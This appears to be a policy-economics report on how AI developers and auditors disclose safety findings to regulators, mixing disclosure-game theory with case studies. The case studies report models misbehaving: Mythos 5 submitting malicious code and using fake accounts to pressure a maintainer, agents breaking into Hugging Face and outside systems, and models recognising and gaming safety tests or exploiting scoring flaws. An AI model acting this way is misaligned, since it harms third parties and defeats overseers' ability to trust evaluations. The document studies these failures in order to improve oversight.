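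If the overlap is slight and the net cost is well away from zero, the results for independent findings should hold, because a small change in the assumptions should move the thresholds only slightly. But those effects were already small. For two sources with the same interests and a disclosure cost of 0.1, independent findings lower the reported share from 48.2 to 46.9 percent, and a shared finding raises it to 51.4 percent. If the effect changed in proportion to the overlap, it would disappear at an overlap of around 30 percent. That figure is only a rough indication of how little overlap might be needed, because there is no proof that the effect changes in proportion.

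In the running example, the effect has the same direction in both limits, independent findings and a shared finding, for opponents with a disclosure cost and for allies with a concealment cost. It is natural to guess that the direction is also the same when findings partly overlap, but neither argument covers that case. The proof for independent findings fails if there is any overlap, and the calculation for a shared finding relies on each source knowing exactly what the other would report.

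Battaggion and Karakoç (2022), in *On the bright side of correlation information transmission*, studied experts whose advice the decision-maker cannot verify and whose biases it does not know for certain. Correlation between the experts' information generally made honest advice harder to sustain, but high correlation could discipline a strongly biased expert. Their setting differs too much from one with verifiable findings to settle the question, but the result suggests that more overlap may not always have the same effect.

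Evaluators who share a blind spot may both learn nothing or, worse, both get a reassuring result from a dangerous model. The theory assumes that the regulator knows about the overlap and discounts the second result accordingly. If the regulator instead treats the results as independent, two reports of 0.8 based on the same evidence will raise its belief to 0.94, when 0.8 is correct.

This mistake also changes the sources' incentives to disclose. If the regulator understands the overlap, a developer that knows the auditor will report 0.8 has no reason to bear a disclosure cost of 0.1 to repeat it. If the regulator counts the same evidence twice, the second report raises the regulator's belief by at least 0.14, which exceeds the disclosure cost, so the developer reports as well. This regulator would see more reports and less free-riding, but would be more confident in the model's safety than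 the evidence justifies.

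## How alike are the methods of AI evaluators?

Evaluators' findings can overlap because an auditor reads the developer's own results, because both run the same test, or because they run different tests that all miss the same danger. Documents from 2025 and 2026 contain examples of all three, and the fullest record concerns Anthropic's Claude Mythos models.

### Who tested the Mythos models

Anthropic releases each of these models in two forms, Fable and Mythos. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos has looser safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). The table lists what two outside evaluators, METR and the UK's AISI, did with three versions.

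| Model | METR | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 38 of its hardest software tasks and one open-ended research task | A hacking challenge on a simulated network, run 43 times |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview and a few tests of METR's own | Nothing before release |
| Mythos 5.2 | A model-training contest, a questionnaire and an interview | Alignment tests on a pre-release version |

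The AISI column has a gap because Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to the institute. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reported that the company had never before bypassed it.

METR's and AISI's tests barely overlap. METR tested how much AI research the models could automate, while AISI tested hacking and whether the models stay within their instructions. Only Anthropic tested all of these areas as well as help with biological weapons, so most of the overlap is between Anthropic and each of the other two.

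Outsiders also tend to get the same kind of access. Charnock and colleagues found that most test a model through an API, which lets software send requests to the model. Some get a special version. For example, METR and SecureBio, a group that tests for biological risks, have worked with models that had their usual refusals removed.

### When several evaluators read the same result

For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on what Anthropic told it. It also ran a small number of tests during ten business days of API access. Anthropic's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, then described METR's findings as consistent with the company's own assessment. The two assessments were unlikely to differ much, since they shared much of the same evidence. A regulator who counted them as two separate confirmations would make the double-counting mistake described earlier.

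With Mythos 5, the evidence went the other way. AISI's hacking challenge led to the incident that AISI reported in August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model acted outside its task in nine of the 43 runs. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. On the same day in October, Anthropic and AISI each published an analysis of what had gone wrong.

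XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both evaluators found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested. They disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because the models realised they were being tested. The main theory leaves out such disputes.

A second reviewer can be useful even without new data. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models broke into real systems during hacking tests, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that, while assembling material for METR, the company noticed that its search had left out a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth case.

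### Shared tests, tools and graders

Evaluators increasingly use the same software. AISI publishes Inspect, a free toolkit for running evaluations, and in June 2026 it began releasing more of the code behind its own tests. METR moved its main software tasks to Inspect in early 2026. AISI's US counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also adapted for Inspect a public test of whether attackers can hijack AI agents.

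Sharing a toolkit is a much weaker form of overlap than sharing a test, because evaluators can use the same toolkit to test different things. Still, a fault in a shared tool can affect everyone who uses it. All four of Anthropic's break-ins happened in evaluations built by one outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. If several developers bought their tests from one supplier, such an error could affect them all.

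Running the same test twice gives some independent information, because results vary by chance. Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of 43 runs, but a second evaluator repeating those runs could easily have seen 5 or 13. More runs reduce this random error but don't correct a flaw in the test itself. So the more times two evaluators run the same test, the less each one's results add to the other's.

AI graders are another source of shared error. Many evaluations produce too much text for people to read, so another AI model scores the answers. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight models' resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) and checked the AI graders against human judgments. The graders tended to label safe answers as unsafe. Two evaluators who used those graders would both overstate the danger, and their agreement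 would look like independent confirmation.

### Evaluation awareness

Different tests can miss the same problem if the cause lies in the model. The main candidate is *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could mislead every evaluator. Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly passed emissions tests by detecting them and switching to a cleaner mode.

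Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, give the example of a coding assistant with an even chance of being misaligned, which here means that it would deliberately write insecure code one time in a hundred. If it passes 1,000 tests, the chance that it is misaligned falls below 1 in 20,000. This result depends on the assistant behaving the same way in tests as in real use.

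Suppose there is also a one-in-ten chance that a misaligned assistant can recognise tests of this kind and behaves well in all of them. (This extension and its numbers are not in the paper.) After 1,000 passes, the chance that the assistant is misaligned is still about 9 percent. It stays at about 9 percent if the assistant passes another 1,000 tests of the same kind run by a second evaluator. It falls to about 1 percent if the second evaluator's tests are so different that recognising one kind doesn't help the assistant recognise the other, and it again has a one-in-ten chance of spotting them. How much the second set of tests differs from the first therefore matters far more than how large it is or who runs it.

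AI models now commonly recognise evaluations. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported in December that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Good behaviour in those tests is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, unless someone can show that the suspicion did not affect the model's behaviour. Other evaluators using similar scenarios should expect the same problem.

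The figure does not show that the model was sure it was in a test, that it behaved differently as a result, or that it can tell tests from real work. Judging whether it can tell them apart would require knowing how often it also suspects a test in ordinary use. If it did so half the time, its suspicion would raise the probability of a test from 50 percent to only about 66 percent.

Another measurement comes closer to behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an audit in which Anthropic looked inside its models for signs that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. Anthropic found these signs in 43 percent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema criticises Anthropic for not saying how much the choices changed, or whether they changed for better or worse.

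A blind spot that evaluators share may produce false alarms as well as missed problems, if models misjudge what the evaluator wants. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' behaviour in safety tests at OpenAI with comparable decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for changed the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct.

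*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports the more worrying pattern, from a small experiment in which models worked on a task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 percent of attempts, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment measured agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 percent. The line gives a clue to the test's purpose, so the result is compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's. It comes from one environment and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

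The same post suggests how a second method might help. Fable 5.2 took almost no shortcuts in most of the environments built to tempt it, but it exploited flaws in the scoring system of an ordinary programming task. An evaluator using only the first kind of test would have reported a large improvement in honesty.

The problem extends beyond Anthropic. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that evaluation awareness in Chinese models had risen within months from almost none to near the level of American models. For *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI*, Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues (2026) ran more than 1,000 scenarios on 11 openly available models and found risky behaviour in 14 to 73 percent of cases, depending on the model. Newer generations did much better. The researchers had kept words like "test" out of the prompts, but could not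 rule out that the newer models had simply become better at recognising evaluations.

The 25 experts AISI interviewed for *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* disagreed about whether scenarios designed to tempt a model into misbehaving provide meaningful evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists, among the limitations of its case for safety, that evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than Anthropic believes.

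Bad behaviour is easier to interpret than good behaviour. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated AISI's hacking incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said real people would be harmed. Models from other companies behaved similarly. The researchers recommend treating misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

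### How often do evaluators agree?

Few exercises directly measure how far evaluators agree. In the best known, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models with some external safeguards relaxed, and published the results in August 2025. Anthropic judged OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to be at least as well aligned as its own models, but was more concerned about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which cooperated more readily with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models followed a developer's instructions well when a user's request conflicted with them, but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini.

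Neither company's conclusions simply favoured its own products, which is mildly encouraging. But each company used its own tests, so the exercise cannot show how often two evaluators get the same answer when they measure the same thing.

In late 2024, the UK and US government institutes both tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. On 40 public hacking challenges, the US institute found that the model solved one fewer than the best comparison model. The UK institute used a partly private set and found the model somewhat ahead. These results don't really conflict, because a difference of one challenge in 40 could easily be due to chance. In 2025, institutes from several countries tested AI agents together, mainly to learn how the testers' choices of settings and graders affect the results.

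The closest recent comparison concerns how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, says that the company's internal measures do not show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of development. Mowshowitz reports that in early November METR estimated a speed-up of about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3. METR's central estimate is compatible with Anthropic's finding, but its range extends well beyond a doubling. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic should have concluded that Mythos 5.2 had crossed its threshold for automated research, so a regulator may face a dispute over how to respond even when evaluators' estimates are close.

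### Common standards or varied methods?

A common test makes results comparable. If two developers use different questions and graders, a regulator cannot tell whether a better score reflects a safer model or an easier test. The MLCommons benchmark runs the same prompts with and without a jailbreak and scores the answers by the same criteria, so any difference is due to the jailbreak. With the jailbreak, unsafe answers rose from 11 to 19 percent on average. A common format would also spare developers from preparing a different report for every reader.

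But developers can tune their models to do well on a widely used test. Maple and colleagues keep their attack prompts secret partly to prevent this. They note that a developer can train a model to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, even a harmless request. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it, and the researchers could not tell whether this reflected real robustness.

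Tests also become too easy as models improve. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports METR's March 2026 estimate that Mythos Preview could succeed half the time on tasks that would take a person at least 16 hours, with a margin of error from 8.5 to 55 hours. When METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 in June, its hardest tasks could no longer set an upper limit on the model's ability. If every evaluator had relied on those tasks, none of them could have set that limit.

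Even a single organisation can use varied methods. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring of models during training and internal use, simulations of deployment, and auditors who actively search for failures. Monitoring real use is especially valuable against evaluation awareness, because the model has no test to recognise. Evaluators working inside a company can also find problems that they could not find through an API. Charnock and colleagues report that a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

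Regulators could partly reconcile the two aims by standardising what a report must contain, such as the model version, the number of runs, the grader and the kind of access, while asking evaluators to use different tests. A small common set of tests would still be useful for comparison, as long as nobody treated a pass from a second evaluator on those tests as much additional evidence.

### Which theoretical case fits each arrangement

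An auditor who works from the developer's scores resembles the case in which both hold the finding or neither does, where each is most tempted to leave reporting to the other. The match is imperfect because METR saw the scores that Anthropic chose to send, and an auditor in that position cannot expose a result that the developer withholds. The match would be much closer if auditors had the same access as the company's own risk assessors, as Charnock and colleagues recommend.

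Two evaluators who separately run the same test many times each are close to the shared-finding case in which either may lack the finding. Outside evaluators often lack a finding; AISI, for example, did not take part in testing Mythos 5.1.

METR's tests of research ability and AISI's hacking tests fit neither case, because they address different dangers. These evaluators should have little effect on each other's reporting, much like two developers who report on separate models.

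When evaluators study the same danger with different tests, their results still partly overlap because of evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. No theorem establishes whether adding evaluators increases or reduces disclosure under partial overlap. The overlap may also be uneven, because if models behave better when they recognise a test, reassuring results will tend to be wrong together, while alarming ones remain closer to independent.

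The main theorem assumes fully independent findings, which seem to be rare. The two estimates of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research are perhaps the nearest example, but METR's assessment drew on extensive internal information from Anthropic (METR, 2026).

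## Is it costlier for AI developers and auditors to report or to hide?

An added auditor should make a developer report less if reporting is costlier on balance than hiding, and more if hiding is costlier. Companies don't publish either cost, so the best evidence comes from laws, contracts and companies' past conduct. As of December 2026, most fines for hiding a finding are tiny compared with the value of a model release, and they apply to few evaluation results. Reporting can expose a developer to lawsuits and cause an auditor to lose access to future models. Reporting is therefore probably costlier than hiding in most situations. The main exceptions are serious incidents covered by European law and findings that somebody else is likely to expose.

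### What the laws require

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the law requires the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents.

New York's RAISE Act now follows the same pattern. In March 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments that brought it closer to SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The state cannot impose fines under the act until January 2027. Illinois has enacted a third such law, which also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance.

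The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Developers can show they comply by signing a Code of Practice, which sets deadlines for these reports and calls for independent evaluators to test the models.

The table compares the three sets of rules. The American deadlines come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), and the American fines from Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The European figures come from Article 101 of the Act and from the Code.

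| Law | Fines possible from | Deadline for reporting an incident | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | August 2, 2026 | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

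How much these fines matter depends on what is at stake for the developer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it would pay $1 billion to move a regulator from certain that a model is unsafe to certain that it is safe, and that it expects a one-in-ten chance of being caught if it hides a finding. California's maximum fine costs it an expected $100,000, or 0.0001 on the scale of beliefs, too little to affect its decision. If the developer's turnover is $30 billion, the European maximum is $900 million. The expected fine is $90 million, or 0.09, which in the running example would lower a lone developer's threshold from 0.414 to 0.327 if reporting were free. So only the European fine is large enough to matter much, and the Commission may impose far less than the maximum.

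### Which findings the law covers

Fines give developers no reason to report findings that the law lets them keep private. Most evaluation results are not incidents, and California narrowed its definition of an incident while SB 53 was still a bill. According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators restricted some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm, exempted false statements made reasonably and in good faith, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows that an earlier version would also have required annual independent audits from 2030, with a summary of each going to the Attorney General, but the final law has no such requirement.

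OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, which was an early test of these definitions. California said the intrusion did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) explain in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the same incident was reportable in Europe, but they warn that future incidents may not be. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify* that California still has to secure, among other things, fuller reporting of serious incidents to the government.

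SB 53 also lets the state fine a developer for breaking its own safety framework. A more specific framework is easier to break, so this rule gives developers a reason to promise little. Stelling and colleagues' December 2025 study of twelve frameworks found that some commitments had become weaker over time without clear justification. SB 53 had not yet taken effect, so its fines can hardly be the main cause, but they do nothing to reverse the trend.

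Outsiders can notice when a promised document is missing. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control over its models, but had not done so for its latest releases (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The group didn't need access to OpenAI's systems to make this allegation. Outsiders would find it much harder to notice that a developer had left one bad result out of a published assessment.

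### Investigators, investors and employees

Other authorities can make hiding safety findings risky even where the AI laws don't. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the US Federal Trade Commission had demanded documents from both companies over possible violations of consumer protection law. The commission is using its power over unfair or deceptive practices, and it later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). A company that advertises a model as safe while holding a result that suggests otherwise therefore risks a similar investigation.

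Subpoenas raise the chance that a hidden finding comes to light, but they can also discourage a developer from running tests, because without a test there is no result for investigators to demand. Higher penalties have the same drawback in Xu and Suen's model.

Anthropic also has to satisfy securities law since it listed its shares on November 19, 2026. The Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) puts the base offering at 980 million shares at $83 each. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can recover losses if a company's registration statement left out an important fact that it had to include, but only to the extent that the omission caused the shares to fall below the offer price. With that many shares, each dollar of such a fall could cost a company up to $980 million, nearly a thousand times California's maximum fine.

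That rule covers only what the company should have stated at the time of the offering. For later findings, the main anti-fraud rule is narrower. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that investors cannot sue under it over pure silence, only over omissions that make a company's statements misleading. A listed developer that says nothing about a test is therefore safer from such suits than one that publishes only the reassuring results. Securities law also does not require a company to tell a safety regulator anything, although a regulator can read whatever investors read.

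Employees can also reveal hidden findings. SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. The protection covers reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But according to the Assembly analysis, legislators removed contractors from the protection, so an auditor working under contract probably cannot rely on it.

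### What reporting costs a developer

Legal exposure is probably the biggest disadvantage of reporting, because a detailed account of a failure can be used as evidence against the company that wrote it. Charnock and colleagues note that once a developer shares board minutes, incident reports or unredacted safety reports with outside evaluators, a court or agency may be able to compel their disclosure. A developer may also fear that evaluators with broad access will find other improprieties.

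Reporting an alarming finding costs more than reporting a reassuring one, because a finding that a model failed to hack a bank gives nobody a reason to sue. An alarming report could also lower a listed developer's share price, whatever the regulator decides. In Kartik and colleagues' model, by contrast, every report costs the same.

Reporting a safety finding need not delay a release under present law. California's SB 53 does not require the state to approve a model before release, so a developer can file its report and proceed without waiting for approval. If regulators did hold up releases while they read reports, a developer whose new model would earn $10 million a day would lose $300 million in a month of waiting, even if the regulator was reassured in the end.

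A report may also contain dangerous material, such as instructions for an attack, or reveal the developer's methods. The developer may also lose its lead over competitors, depending on who else can read the report. Confidential channels reduce these risks. SB 53 exempts incident reports and risk assessments sent to California's Office of Emergency Services from the state's public records law. New York will let developers meet its incident rule by following equivalent federal rules, if its regulator approves them, and sending the state a copy of the report, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Developers would then not have to write a second report on the same event.

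### What auditors are free to publish

What an auditor stands to lose by reporting or hiding a finding depends mostly on its contract with the developer. None of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined commits the company to letting outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. The frameworks scored low overall, with a median of 18 percent of what the researchers looked for and a high of 34 percent, for Anthropic's.

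Those scores measure written promises, and companies sometimes do better in practice. For METR's Frontier Risk Report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied non-public information and let METR publish without their approval. The published version still left out some supporting context without marking each omission.

The options for publication range from nothing to a detailed report. A fuller report gives outsiders more to check, but it also exposes the developer to more legal and security risk, so the developer may refuse to host the audit. Charnock and colleagues, who set out these options, add that there may be pressure to leave out a near miss because it did no harm, even if it revealed an important weakness. They recommend detailed reports at least every quarter, with evaluators keeping editorial control and stating whether any redactions affect their conclusions.

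Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed similar limits. He would let a developer redact material that is commercially sensitive, security-sensitive, legally privileged or confidential to a third party, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable. Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, have committed their companies to hosting such evaluators.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI used its broader redaction rights in last summer's investigation. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, and METR paraphrased others. METR says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

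METR took no payment for the work, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. But an auditor can depend on a developer without being paid. METR acknowledges in a footnote that its work relies on good relationships with companies. It knew its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and this affected its judgment calls in drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. Few auditors have described this risk so openly, and the risk grows the more unwelcome the finding is.

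An auditor that hid an important finding would also risk its reputation, which is a serious deterrent for a group like METR. But its reputation would suffer only if readers found out, which is difficult when the evidence is on the developer's computers. Private auditors therefore probably lose more by reporting an unfavourable finding than by softening it. The difference would be smaller if developers promised by contract not to sue evaluators for good-faith work, as Charnock and colleagues suggest.

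Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, under a voluntary accord with the White House, according to Reuters (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. How much these auditors raise the cost of hiding findings will depend on whether they may report them to the government without the developer's permission. Charnock and colleagues favour allowing this for the most serious unresolved concerns, but expect it to be hard to establish while audits remain voluntary.

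### Who disclosed what after the Hugging Face break-in

On June 27, 2026, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. On-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. This became public two months later, when Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) covered OpenAI's technical report.

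Hugging Face disclosed the break-in first, announcing on July 16 that an AI agent had entered its systems and that it did not know which model was responsible. On July 21, OpenAI identified the models as its own. Willison set out this timeline on his weblog.

Accounts differ slightly on what OpenAI knew in between. Its July statement, quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, credited its own security team with discovering the models' anomalous activity. According to OpenAI's later report, cited in Hochberg (2026), *Fixed or just hidden?*, the company recognised the intruders as its own models only after Hugging Face's announcement. Both can be true if the team had noticed odd behaviour without connecting it to the break-in. But until July 21, a regulator could not have told whether OpenAI was silent because it didn't know or because it didn't want to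 say.

OpenAI then disclosed a good deal. It informed the European AI Office and brought in METR and Redwood Research at the end of July. When the investigators pointed out gaps in their data, OpenAI invited them back twice, extending a planned two-day visit to six days. On August 26, OpenAI and the investigators published separate reports (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). In its report, OpenAI revealed that the agents had also reached other companies' environments, including that of a Modal Labs customer. METR had not seen that report in advance and did not check its claims.

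By the time OpenAI disclosed its model's role in the Hugging Face breach, hiding it would probably have hurt the company more than reporting it. Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026), and someone might have traced them to OpenAI. OpenAI may also have had other reasons to disclose it. It even asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, 2026).

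In November California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI despite its openness about the hack, saying that the company's lack of safeguards had led to it, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). The suit concerns the safeguards, not the disclosure, and Bonta might have sued even if OpenAI had kept quiet, once the source of the attack was known. But another developer with a similar incident that nobody else has noticed could easily decide not to disclose it.

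### The dismissals at OpenAI

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press gave both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

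The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way Korbak communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged people from disagreeing openly about safety.

These accounts don't settle what happened. If OpenAI is right, employees who stick to approved channels have little to fear, but if the researchers are right, even employees whose job is to inform an outside evaluator may be at risk. Remaining employees can't be sure which is true, so many will probably be more careful about what they tell an auditor. SB 53 offers them limited help because its whistleblower rules don't list outside evaluators like METR as recipients. An auditor that depends on staff for information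 may therefore uncover less than its formal access suggests.

### More sources make hiding riskier

In Kartik and colleagues' model, the net cost of reporting stays the same however many sources there are. This assumption is doubtful when much of the cost of hiding is the risk of getting caught, because an added auditor may catch the developer.

For the invented developer described earlier, a report costs $200,000 and hiding a finding carries a one-in-ten chance of a $1 million fine. Adding an auditor with a one-in-three chance of exposing the hidden finding would raise the total chance of exposure from 10 to 40 percent. The finding would stay hidden only if the auditor and everyone else missed it, which has a probability of 2/3 × 0.9, or 0.6.

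| Auditors added | Chance of exposure | Expected fine | Net cost of reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 1 | 40% | $400,000 | −$200,000 |
| 2 | 60% | $600,000 | −$400,000 |

One auditor is enough to make hiding a finding costlier than reporting it. With a fixed disclosure cost of 0.1, adding a second source with the same interests raises the developer's disclosure threshold from 0.518 to 0.531. But if the developer would pay $1 million to move the regulator from certainty of one conclusion to certainty of the opposite, and the fine applies to any hidden finding, the greater risk of exposure alone lowers the threshold from 0.518 to 0.228. This drop, which the theory leaves out, is more than twenty times as large as the rise it predicts.

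This depends on the auditor being able to show that the developer had the finding. An auditor with access to the developer's records can do that. One that tests the model from outside may discover the same danger, but that doesn't prove the developer knew about it.

An auditor's contract can also decide whether reporting or hiding costs the developer more, because it can limit what the auditor tells the regulator. Suppose the auditor sees the hidden finding half the time. If it can pass on two thirds of what it sees, it has the one-in-three chance of exposing the finding assumed above. If its contract lets the developer block nine findings in ten, the chance falls to one in twenty. The total chance of exposure is then 14.5 percent and the expected fine is $145,000, so reporting still costs the developer $55,000 more than hiding.

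The size of the fine also matters. With $1 billion at stake, a $1 million fine makes the cost of concealment only 0.001 of that amount, even if exposure is certain. By raising the chance of exposure, added auditors can change a developer's decision only if exposure brings a much larger penalty, such as a European fine, an investors' lawsuit or the loss of the regulator's trust.

Penalties for hiding could also shrink as the number of sources grows, as in Carlin, Davies and Iannaccone's model. A regulator might penalize a developer less for hiding something the regulator had already learned from someone else.

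### When only bad news must be reported

The last calculation applied the fine to every hidden finding, but a safety law is unlikely to punish a developer for hiding good news. Suppose instead that the developer must report only findings of 0.3 or lower. Reporting costs 0.2, the fine is 1, and everything else is as in the running example. Suppose also that the auditors expose hidden findings only after the regulator has decided, which isolates the effect of exposure. The figures are again new calculations.

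| Auditors added | Findings the developer reports | Silence belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 0.628 | 0.428 |
| 1 | 0.236 to 0.3, and above 0.636 | 0.436 |
| 2 | 0.073 to 0.3, and above 0.673 | 0.473 |

With two auditors, the developer no longer has a single threshold for reporting. It reports most of the findings that the law covers but hides the most dangerous ones, because it gains the most from hiding those and the fine is the same for every finding. A fine that rose with the danger would reduce this hiding.

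The developer also hides every finding between 0.3 and 0.673, where it has no duty to report. That range widens as auditors join. Since the developer now reports most bad findings, its silence looks less suspicious, and it has less need to publish moderately good ones. Adding an auditor therefore makes the developer report more of the alarming findings and fewer of the reassuring ones. The regulator still gains, because its expected loss falls from 0.2253 to 0.2246 with one auditor and to 0.2179 with two.

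The table below gives a judgment for each kind of source as of December 2026. The predictions are based on both the theory for independent findings and the risk of exposure.

| Source | Dominant cost | Predicted effect of one more source |
|---|---|---|
| Developer with a reassuring or ambiguous finding | Disclosure cost, since hiding it rarely brings a penalty | Reports slightly less |
| Developer with an alarming test result that no law clearly covers | Disclosure cost, mainly legal exposure | Reports less, unless the new source can see its records and is free to report them |
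| Developer with a serious incident reportable in the EU | Concealment cost, if it expects a large fine | Reports more |
| Private auditor that depends on developers for access | Disclosure cost, highest for unwelcome findings | Reports less |
| Government institute such as AISI | Unclear: its job is to inform the government, but it needs developers' cooperation | Unclear, probably small |
| Rival that has tested a competitor's model | Disclosure cost, since it has no duty to report | Reports slightly less |

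## What if rivals learn from the report as well?

A developer that reports a dangerous finding may also reveal how far its research has come. For example, only a very capable AI model can break into a well-defended network, so a competitor that learns of a model that can do this may conclude that it is falling behind and hurry to catch up. Economists call the loss a developer suffers when competitors learn from its report a *proprietary cost*. Kartik and colleagues count it as a disclosure cost and give the example of a drink whose published ingredients reveal a secret recipe. In their model the cost is fixed, but the harm a warning does to the developer depends on what competitors infer from it.

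Ding, of Renmin University of China, added that inference to the theory in November 2026. The setting has one developer that may report, one rival that may speed up its research, and defenders who act on warnings.

### A warning with two audiences

The developer tests its AI model and may find verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability. It also knows whether its research is advanced, meaning it has passed a milestone and holds a lead that the rival could still close. Dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects. Reporting one takes work, such as validating the result and redacting details that would help an attacker. The amount of work is random, and only the developer knows it.

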